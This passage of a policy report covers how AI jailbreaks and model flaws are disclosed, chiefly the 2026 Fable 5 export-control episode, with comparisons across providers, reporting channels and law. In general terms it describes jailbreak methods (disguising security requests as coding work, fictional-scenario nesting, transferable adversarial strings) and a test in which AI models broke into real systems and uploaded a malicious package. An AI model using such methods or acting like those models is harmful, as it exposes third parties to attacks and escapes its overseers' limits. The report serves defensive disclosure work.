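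On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent the same day and stressed that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks, although Jassy had raised the subject himself.

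Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the call cited a "national security threat" but gave no further details. The Commerce Department's letter imposing export controls arrived shortly after 5 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access.

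According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called back Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that evening after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline for everyone. Lutnick replied that this was the aim.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company, according to Fortune (2026). If the government already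 wanted controls, a faster response to Amazon's report might not have prevented them.

### When did Anthropic learn of the jailbreak?

The exact day Amazon first contacted Anthropic does not appear to be public. Three days after the order, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fix this code* that it was still unclear. Herrera and Nolan later placed the warning before Jassy's calls but gave no date.

In a statement on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order and had checked whether other models could do the same things. It therefore received that report no later than that day.

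There is some evidence for an earlier date. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who had objected to NDAs, to read the report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the company had shared it privately and that nobody expected an export control, which suggests that she received it before the order. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) places her involvement after the models went offline.

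If Amazon found the jailbreak after the public release, as Herrera and Nolan's account implies, Anthropic had at most about three days between the warning and the order, and perhaps only one. Google's deadline is seven days even for software bugs that attackers are already using. Amazon and Anthropic may have intended to follow ordinary coordinated disclosure, but the government learned of the flaw so soon that they had no time to agree on a disclosure window.

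### How serious was it?

The three main accounts disagree about what the jailbreak released. According to Moussouris, the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped with a request that looked like ordinary programming work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to produce scripts for testing the fixes. Moussouris does not consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model to find, fix and test bugs.

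Anthropic accepted that its safeguards had let through something they should have stopped, but considered it minor. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

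That single piece of code may explain much of the disagreement. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that, according to several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, the company was mainly worried about Fable 5's ability to write such demonstrations, called proofs of concept. Security teams use proofs of concept to understand a bug and check that a patch works, but attackers can develop them into real attacks. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It acknowledged the exploit code on 30 June.

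The administration considered the jailbreak a threat to national security. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but Axios gives no results from them. According to a summary of Politico's reporting by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Amodei's arguments did not persuade officials, who believed they had proof.

One official responded to the comparison with other models by telling Axios that those models weren't a national security threat because they did not exceed the bar that Mythos had set. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the more dangerous abilities out of reach. A technique that at first released something harmless might release something worse after more work, but Anthropic's comparison could show only what the technique had released so far.

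Still, the public evidence points to a minor jailbreak. Much weaker models could do everything it required, and Anthropic found that it had exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and chose Moussouris as its reviewer, so neither the comparisons nor the review is fully independent. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also said that the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. By 15 June, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter he organised against the controls, although most of them had not read Amazon's report. The government has given much less public evidence for its view.

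### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first responded that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter.

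These accounts may describe the same conversations. Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious and, according to the administration, would not withdraw the model voluntarily. Officials who had asked for action could have heard that as a refusal. Politico quoted an official who called the controls a last resort after hours of begging the company. But arguing that a flaw is minor is different from refusing to fix it, and only the administration's side claims that Anthropic refused outright.

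It is also unclear what officials wanted. Herrera and Nolan report that officials demanded Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models, but Anthropic's source told Axios that they demanded removal. If Anthropic really had only 90 minutes, the option to fix the jailbreak would have meant little, because even Sangfor's fast automated system needs at least 16 hours to retrain and check a much smaller classifier. Anthropic could still have added a crude temporary block or paused access while it worked on a fix. The administration source said that either a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

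Moussouris took a third position, that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic had shared her view on 12 June, it would have had a reason to refuse to attempt a fix. However, the company trained a new classifier soon afterwards, which suggests either that it disagreed with her or that it changed its mind because it lost its two best models.

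### Eighteen days to a new classifier

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. Nicholas Carlini, who led the model extraction work before joining Anthropic, was among those due to meet the Commerce Department the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks ended on Tuesday without agreement, and the controls stayed in place.

According to a US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only refining its changes. Two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, tested the changes and decided they weren't good enough, so Anthropic made more. Agency heads then approved them one by one. Anthropic doesn't mention a rejected version. It writes that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards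 were strong overall but wanted this gap closed.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. In exchange, the company had promised to look for and address security problems, work on standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

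The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The behaviour could therefore be blocked, contrary to Moussouris's claim, though blocking it did hurt defenders, as Moussouris had said it would. In a later article, Moussouris still criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs while their adversaries keep working.

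The repair may not have made anyone much safer. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could already find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Someone could probably still find those bugs with Opus 4.8. The classifier would matter more if the same technique could eventually have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, as the government appeared to fear.

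The 18 days between the order and its removal are a poor measure of how long the repair took, because they include a stalled negotiation, at least one rejected version of the classifier, and approvals from several agencies. Anthropic doesn't say when the final version was ready, but the technical work may have taken a week or less. Users, including the great majority who had never asked the model about security, were without it for all 18 days.

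Unusually, details of the jailbreak became public before the new classifier was in place. On the evening it withdrew the model, Anthropic revealed that the jailbreak existed, and Moussouris had publicly described the technique by 15 June. This would ordinarily have given attackers a working method, but the withdrawal had cut off their access to Fable 5, so the public learned about the flaw early with little extra risk from that model.

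Anthropic changed how it handles reports afterwards. It opened its cyber jailbreak channel, started work on a severity scale, and said it was creating a team for round-the-clock monitoring of the main places where people submit jailbreaks. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promised to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it didn't say how quickly it would confirm it.

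### The intervals compared

In the table, a dash means that the date or outcome is not publicly known.

| Case | Found | Reported to provider | Provider's response | Blocked or repaired | Made public | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT training data | 11 July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | — | Request flagged by December 2023 | 28 November 2023, after 90 days | The model had still memorised the text, and variants worked in early 2024 |
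| Part of a production model | — | Before publication | OpenAI confirmed the results | Before publication | 11 March 2024 | More expensive versions of the attack |
| EchoLeak | By January 2025 | January 2025 | Microsoft began a repair | May 2025, after about four months | 11 June 2025, after about five months | Prompt injection by other routes |
| xAI universal jailbreak | By October 2025 | October 2025 | Automated reply only | — | 3 August 2026, without the method | Possibly everything |
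| Pliny's universal jailbreak | By July 2026 | — | — | — | Method withheld | Possibly everything |
| Fable 5 | Around 9–11 June 2026 | By 12 June 2026 | Disputed the severity | Withdrawn 12 June; new classifier by 30 June | Existence on 12 June, technique by 15 June | More false alarms; other models can do the same work |

The speed of the response had little to do with how dangerous the flaw was. Fable 5's jailbreak, which was probably minor, involved several government agencies and led to a new classifier within three weeks. The xAI report contained evidence of help with a chemical weapon and got no human reply in nine months. The difference was outside pressure, since Amazon's chief executive could speak to the Treasury secretary and Barton-Cooper could only send an email.

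Deadlines mattered less than one would expect from the software convention. Only the training-data team is known to have held a provider to a fixed deadline, and it published while the underlying weakness was still in the model. Aim waited for a complete fix before publishing. Barton-Cooper could have published in January, but his jailbreak was too dangerous to release in full, so the end of a 90-day window would have given him little leverage over xAI.

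In the four cases where the provider's response is known, the provider stopped a particular method but left some of the weakness in place. Dropbox's variants show that the remaining weakness can matter within months. The repairs were still useful because they made the attacks harder, but when a provider says publicly that it has "fixed" a model-level flaw, it is usually worth asking which version of the attack it tried.

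These cases show that a four-month repair or a nine-month silence is possible, but they are not a fair sample, so they can't show how common either one is. They are public because the researchers wanted to publish, the provider ignored the researchers, or a government intervened. Three of the teams worked for large technology companies or a security firm with an interest in publicity, and they could reach the right people more easily than most researchers can. Quick repairs are rarely publicized, and few of those that OpenAI made while UK AISI was testing GPT-5's safeguards have a public date. Other successes and failures are covered by the NDAs in the biological bounties, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many emails went unanswered.

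## When must other companies and governments be told?

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models stays dangerous until all of them have blocked it, but few laws require a reporter or provider to tell the other affected companies. The reporter usually decides which companies to tell, in what order, and when to publish. Providers have legal duties to report to governments, but most apply only after someone has been harmed or attackers have used a flaw.

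### Why one jailbreak can work on several models

Ruth Appel, who worked on the proposal for a standard flaw report, explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that a flaw in one system can also appear in others with similar training data or a similar architecture. The leading chatbots have similar architectures and learn from much of the same public text, and their makers then train them in similar ways to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. For example, some jailbreaks exploit a model's readiness to continue a story, which every provider's training tends to produce.

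Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, in which Andy Zou and his colleagues used small open-weight models to compute strings of apparently meaningless characters. When they added such a string to a harmful request, the small models complied. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude, although the team had no access to those models' internals. The strings worked much less often on Claude than on ChatGPT, so a reporter who finds that a jailbreak works on more than one model should test each model separately and give each company the success rate for its own model.

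Two products can also share a flaw because they contain the same model. People can use Claude through Anthropic's website and API, or inside the coding assistant Cursor. Somebody can also train an open-weight model further and release it under another name with the old flaw still in it.

### Each extra recipient can repair the flaw or leak it

Suppose Mina's jailbreak works on the models of five companies, and each has a 3% chance of leaking it before the publication date. If the risks are independent, the chance of a leak is 3% when she tells one company and 14% when she tells all five. With ten recipients it would be 26%. The 3% figure is invented, but the risk grows with the number of recipients.

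If a researcher doesn't tell a company that a jailbreak works on its model, the company's users will probably stay exposed for the whole disclosure window. That risk usually justifies telling every provider whose model is affected. It doesn't justify sending working prompts to people who can't fix the model, such as the keeper of a public database of AI incidents, because that increases the risk of a leak without protecting anyone in the meantime.

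The date is harder to settle. If each of the five companies has an 80% chance of blocking the jailbreak within 30 days, the chance that all five will is only 33%. Waiting for all of them would let the slowest company decide when the public learns of the flaw, but publishing everything on day 30 would put the slow companies' customers at risk. If Mina instead announces on a fixed date that the jailbreak exists and holds back the prompts until later, the slowest company can't delay the announcement and its customers face less risk. Slow companies also have a reason to hurry, because Mina can say how many of the others have finished.

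A provider that runs its own models can retrain its classifier without publishing anything, so it can protect its users from a shared jailbreak at once, without waiting for its competitors. In contrast, the first company to patch a shared software bug shows attackers where to look in everyone else's products. Attackers who already know the jailbreak prompt may notice that it has stopped working on one service and try it on the others, but the fix did not reveal the prompt to them.

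Mina also has to decide whether to tell one company first. That company would get more time and more influence over the disclosure date, and it may press her not to tell the others. If she writes to all five on the same day and gives them the same disclosure date, none of them can complain of unequal treatment. She doesn't have to tell them who the others are, but they can compare repairs only if she does and her TLP label allows them to discuss the report.

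### One fault and four announcements

In the summer of 2026, four leading AI companies learned of a shared problem and disclosed it one at a time. The problem was an incident during testing, not a jailbreak, since nobody had tricked the models into ignoring their safeguards. But it is a rare public example of several AI companies disclosing the same problem without coordination.

Irregular, a small Israeli company, runs cybersecurity tests of AI models for their developers. In May 2026 it tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in an environment connected to the internet by mistake. The companies had told their models they were in a simulation, and some of the models broke into real organisations' systems. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents,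 won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). It may itself have learned of the problem from a client. *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, says Anthropic alerted Irregular a few days after beginning to analyse its data.

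Anthropic published its account at the end of July. OpenAI followed on 4 August and Meta later that week. Google's part became public only in mid-September, about seven weeks after Anthropic's account.

Because of the delay, the public read for weeks about what seemed to be separate breakouts by different companies' models, when much of the cause was a single badly configured test environment. Irregular could have corrected this early. When Martin asked on 7 August whether other clients had the same problem, a spokesperson declined to give details but said there were "no current open issues". Irregular later said it had already told the affected developers by then.

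A joint announcement would have been clearer, but it might have come later. If the companies had agreed to wait until everyone was ready, and Google had needed until September, the public would have heard nothing in August. It would probably have been better if Irregular had published a short statement as soon as the environment was secure, giving the cause and the number of affected clients, and each company had added its own findings when it had them. Waiting would have had little security benefit, because attackers could not use a test environment that Irregular had already corrected. However, Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, and a coordinator would have had to persuade all of them to allow even a short statement.

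### CERT/CC and the Frontier Model Forum

CERT/CC is the obvious coordinator for a jailbreak that affects several companies. It accepts reports about anyone's system and lets reporters stay anonymous. In April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, the user asked the model to imagine a fictional situation, then moved the conversation to a second situation in which the usual safeguards did not apply.

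The notice shows that a jailbreak can go through the same process as a software bug, but not how many such reports CERT/CC receives or how quickly AI companies respond to them. Few AI researchers seem to use this route. Many of those whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reporting channels, and they were even less familiar with coordinators such as CERT/CC. The team concludes that people who report AI flaws underuse the coordinators that software security already has.

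The largest AI companies can also share information privately under a Frontier Model Forum agreement. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* states that sharing is voluntary.

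The agreement restricts how companies use what they receive, which a TLP label doesn't do. The Forum lists nine permitted purposes, all related to safety or security. A company may train a classifier on a competitor's collection of jailbreaks, test its own model with them or use them to improve its monitoring. It may not use them to make its product more attractive in other ways. The restriction matters because a detailed jailbreak report can show competitors how a company's safeguards work.

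The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at its member companies, but it has not published how many jailbreaks they exchanged or how many they blocked as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether the companies exchange every serious jailbreak or only an occasional collection of them.

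Outsiders also can't tell what happens to their own reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. This is consistent with the Forum's account, because the jailbreaks that members exchange may come from their own testers. If Mina reported her jailbreak to a member company, she couldn't assume that the other five would hear of it.

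A larger gap is that the exchange does not include companies outside the Forum. Neither SpaceXAI nor DeepSeek was among the six members, and FAR.AI had little trouble jailbreaking either company's models in 2026. A technique that all six had blocked could keep working on SpaceXAI's Grok for months. The Forum intends to extend the exchange to other leading AI companies, starting with a pilot, and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

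### Twelve forms for the same flaw

A reporter who wants to tell everyone without a coordinator's help faces a lot of paperwork. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve channels for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Four belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and accept reports only about the company's own systems. The others are run by coordinators, government bodies, incident databases and a bounty company. The table shows seven of the twelve, with the team's own form in the last row.

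| Reporting system | Covers | Anonymous reports? | Fields required | Fields in total | Process for sharing with others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Its own systems | Yes | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Its own systems | No | 8–9 | 10–12 | Yes |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Its own systems | No | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any system | Yes | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any system | No | 18–20 | 28–45 | Yes |
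| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | No | 15 | 53 | Yes |
| 0DIN | Any system | No | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | Yes | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Eight of the twelve have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations, so a lack of rules doesn't fully explain the lack of sharing between AI companies. The forms also differ in their questions and in how they classify flaws, so a reporter can't copy answers from one to another. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although the people who receive reports told the team they need this information to decide what to handle first.

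The team designed FLARE-AI with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose and whether it involves sexual images of children. It then shows only the relevant questions. A reporter can just download the finished report, or select recipients from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators and send it to all those selected at the same time.

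As an example, the team filled in a report about the 2024 attack that extracted the final layer of OpenAI's models. The report describes the method and what the attack recovered, and includes the reporter's plans to publish within 30 days and to notify OpenAI and a public flaw database. Each answer has a standard machine-readable tag, so the recipient's software can sort the report without anyone retyping it.

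FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the format that CERT/CC uses, and a flaw that affects many systems triggers CERT/CC's process for cases with several companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the tool, released in July 2026, a concrete first step towards a central body. CERT/CC's part is essential because FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't negotiate. Somebody still has to propose a disclosure date, answer a company that wants more time and decide what to do if another company leaks.

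Sending a report to every recipient with one click also makes it easier to share it too widely. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, and these can include incident databases. The tool is designed to give developers the full technical details and databases only public information, but a reporter with a dangerous jailbreak should still check the list before sending anything. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so attackers have no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal.

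If a model has produced sexual images of children, the reporter should not send them to any of these recipients, because possessing or sending them can be a crime, whatever the reporter's intentions. FLARE-AI blocks the normal report in such cases and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Most of the twelve systems give no guidance on this.

It is too early to know whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, and the team leaves measuring its effects to later research. Security researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier, and their comments improved the form. Smaller developers may find it harder than large ones to connect their systems to the tool.

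### Two designs for a central body

Two groups want an organisation that would do more than deliver reports. The older proposal is the Disclosure Coordination Center, which Longpre and Appel presented with 32 co-authors in March 2025. It would accept reports about any kind of flaw, including bias and false statements, and send them to everyone who could help, such as suppliers of training data, developers, websites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would be told after a delay, and for sensitive flaws the Center would set its length and handle requests to extend it.

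In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a clearinghouse with a narrower scope and more duties. It would handle flaws in deployed models, mainly jailbreaks, and check the identity of the people who report them. Its staff would rate each jailbreak on a common scale, and outside specialists would check whether the dangerous answers were correct. It would then notify all the affected companies and the relevant parts of government at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. During the embargo, it could host shared examples for every company to use in training its classifier. Afterwards it would help the reporter publish, pay a bounty, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to block them.

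The clearinghouse would solve more of Mina's problems. A shared embargo with a time limit would keep the slowest company from delaying publication indefinitely, and published repair times would embarrass a company that was always last. A shared set of training examples could help that company catch up. The Center's advantage is its broader scope. A model that rates job applicants differently by race may have learned to do so from data that other developers also use, and a body that handled only jailbreaks would have no reason to tell those developers.

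Both proposals still require someone to decide which companies are affected. This means testing the jailbreak on many companies' models, which most providers' usage rules forbid without permission. Notifying every affected company at the same time is also difficult if one rarely answers, or if one makes an open-weight model and can't repair the copies people have downloaded. The open-weight maker could still use the report to improve its next model, but if it leaked the method, it would put users of the other affected models at risk. A coordinator could reasonably give such a company a description of the weakness first and the working prompts later.

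### Money, trust and confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that participating companies should pay for the bounties. If the same companies also paid the staff and outside experts, the clearinghouse would depend on the organisations whose flaws it rated. A government could pay instead, but then companies and researchers might worry about what it would do with a store of working jailbreaks. A mixture of small fixed contributions and public money would give no single contributor much power, although it would take longer to arrange.

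Trust is just as hard to obtain. A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Providers would also have to accept someone else's severity ratings, which they contest in FAR.AI's experience.

A newer initiative shows that attracting the right members can be difficult. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology and financial companies, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Organisations could use it to report AI security incidents, misbehaving AI agents and near misses in confidence. The alliance would study the reports, notify affected parties and identify recurring failures. The alliance had more than 120 members within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Without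 them, the exchange could still warn companies that build on their models but couldn't repair the models.

ProMarket also mentions plans for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, through which AI companies and operators of important services would exchange security information. If several exchanges overlapped, a reporter would have to guess which one reaches which company, which is the problem FLARE-AI was meant to solve.

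NDAs would limit what reporters could share with any of these bodies. If Mina had submitted her jailbreak to a bounty with an NDA, she might need the provider's consent before giving it to a clearinghouse. Anthropic's biological bounty lets the company share whatever participants submit, so Anthropic could pass a jailbreak to the rest of the Forum while the person who found it had to stay silent. A reporter who suspects that a jailbreak transfers to other models should test it on them and read the terms before submitting it anywhere.

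### Does competition law stand in the way?

Competition law forbids some agreements between rivals, and AI companies may fear that joint security work will look like one. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue for a law to ensure that this fear does not deter legitimate cooperation. According to an article in Lawfare, a cautious company may decline to cooperate merely because it thinks officials might object.

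Miller disagrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that companies already have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests because several existing arrangements offer some protection. The Forum's agreement supports his argument, since six competitors have exchanged jailbreaks under it. But their lawyers and the Forum spent about a year defining what they could share, and a small developer could not easily afford that.

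The legal risk also depends on what the companies do together. Telling a competitor that a certain prompt defeats its model helps the competitor improve its product, which is hard to call a restriction of competition. An agreement to delay new models until the companies have all blocked the jailbreak would be much riskier, because customers would lose the chance to buy from whoever was ready first. Companies can do most of what a coordinator would ask without agreeing to delay releases.

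In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), to reduce the uncertainty. It would give developers an "affirmative defense" if they worked together in good faith and only to address an AI security risk that the bill covers. Somebody could still sue them, but they would win if they proved they met these conditions. This is weaker than an exemption, which would make the cooperation lawful from the start, and a company might still worry about the cost of a trial.

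The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, says that current law permits companies to share information about cyber threats but gives no equivalent protection for AI threats. The 2015 information-sharing law may already cover jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking, so a new law would make the most difference for jailbreaks that get it to help with biological weapons. The bill's sponsors, however, were mainly concerned with foreign companies that copy American models by collecting the models' answers.

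The government could also clarify matters without a new law. ProMarket reports that in February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance about cooperation between competitors. A plain statement that companies may warn one another about flaws would remove much of the doubt.

### What governments require

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, which usually means notifying an authority after a defined event because a law requires it. A jailbreak that a researcher has found but nobody has used to do harm normally falls under information sharing. The table shows how five sets of rules apply to such a jailbreak.

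| Rules | Must a provider report an unexploited jailbreak? | Time allowed when a report is due | Effect on an embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No; taking part is voluntary | None set | No rule |
| California's SB 53 | Generally no | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's public-records law does not apply to the reports |
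| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Generally no | 72 hours | No excuse for a late report |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Generally no | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | No, unless attackers are using it | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Authorities may delay passing the report on |

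The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that became Gold Eagle. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. Its wording could cover a product-level flaw in an AI assistant, but probably doesn't cover a weakness in what a model has learned.

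Even for a flaw that fits, a reporter would have reason to hesitate. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the initiative could help organisations decide what to patch first.

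The same order created a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials may find jailbreaks during that time, but the order doesn't require providers to report jailbreaks found after release. The Fable 5 case showed that senior officials can still learn of one through a phone call and use other powers to act on it.

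California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as an injury that follows the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test designed to provoke this. A user tricking a model doesn't fit that description, so a provider that confirmed a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would have to tell California only if somebody had used it to cause harm on the scale the law describes.

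New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident. The June 2025 version of its RAISE Act included any critical failure of a model's technical controls that clearly showed an increased risk of very serious harm, so a provider might have had to report some universal jailbreaks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York's shorter deadline is now the main difference for someone who reports a jailbreak.

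The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act counts harm that a system causes indirectly, so a provider could have to report a jailbreak if someone used the model's answers in an attack. The code of practice that many providers have signed allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, does not apply yet.

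The **Cyber Resilience Act** is the only one of the five laws that requires companies to report vulnerabilities as such. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to report a vulnerability in its product when it has reliable evidence that a malicious person has exploited the vulnerability. A researcher's test of a jailbreak on her own account doesn't meet that condition. The Act applies to software that people install and to the remote computing that software needs to work, so it probably covers an assistant installed on a phone but not a chatbot that people reach only through a website. The clearest case of a reportable vulnerability would be a prompt injection that criminals use to steal email from a phone assistant.

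The manufacturer sends its report to a national security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or another measure is available, which for a model-level flaw could be a new classifier. The national team normally informs its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but it may hold the report back for as long as strictly necessary if coordinated disclosure is under way. Once attacks have begun, the manufacturer must also tell affected users what they can do to protect themselves, even if other details are under embargo.

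From December 2027, the same Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If an app contains another company's model, the app's maker may then have to tell that company about flaws that it can now keep to itself.

None of these laws lets a private embargo override a duty to report. The agreement between Mina and the companies she notifies should therefore let anyone make a legally required report, and require whoever does so to tell the others at once. Otherwise one company could learn from a government agency that a competitor had ended the embargo.

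Because most of these duties depend on harm or attacks, they also depend on what a provider knows about its users. A provider that searches old conversations after receiving a jailbreak may find that criminals have already used it, and may then have 24 hours to warn the authorities, but if it doesn't search, it may have nothing to report. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties, and they have a motive to search less closely for the same reason. A reporter can counter this by asking, in the first message, whether the provider will check its logs for earlier use of the jailbreak and when it expects to finish.

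## Does publishing a model flaw do more good than harm?

Once every affected provider has a report, publishing the flaw is worthwhile only if it does some further good, such as pushing a slow provider to act, letting users protect themselves or giving other researchers a problem to work on. Publishing can also show attackers how to exploit the flaw. Whether the good outweighs the harm depends on the flaw, how soon someone can block it and who else is likely to find it.

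### Publish at once, after a window, or never

Supporters of immediate publication argue that attackers may already know about a flaw, that vendors move faster under public scrutiny, and that users can't guard against a flaw they don't know about. AI researchers borrowed these arguments from computer security in 2019, after OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how others responded. A team at the University of Washington published the code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, reasoning that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that secrecy was poor protection. Two master's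 students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that holding it back was futile.

Those researchers were defending the release of a model, but the same reasoning could justify posting a jailbreak. Other motives for publishing are less principled. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that dissatisfied researchers sometimes publish to get attention, to retaliate or to force a rapid fix. They cite an independent researcher who recently made six Microsoft vulnerabilities public, and warn that companies invite such disclosures when they make legal threats or break promises.

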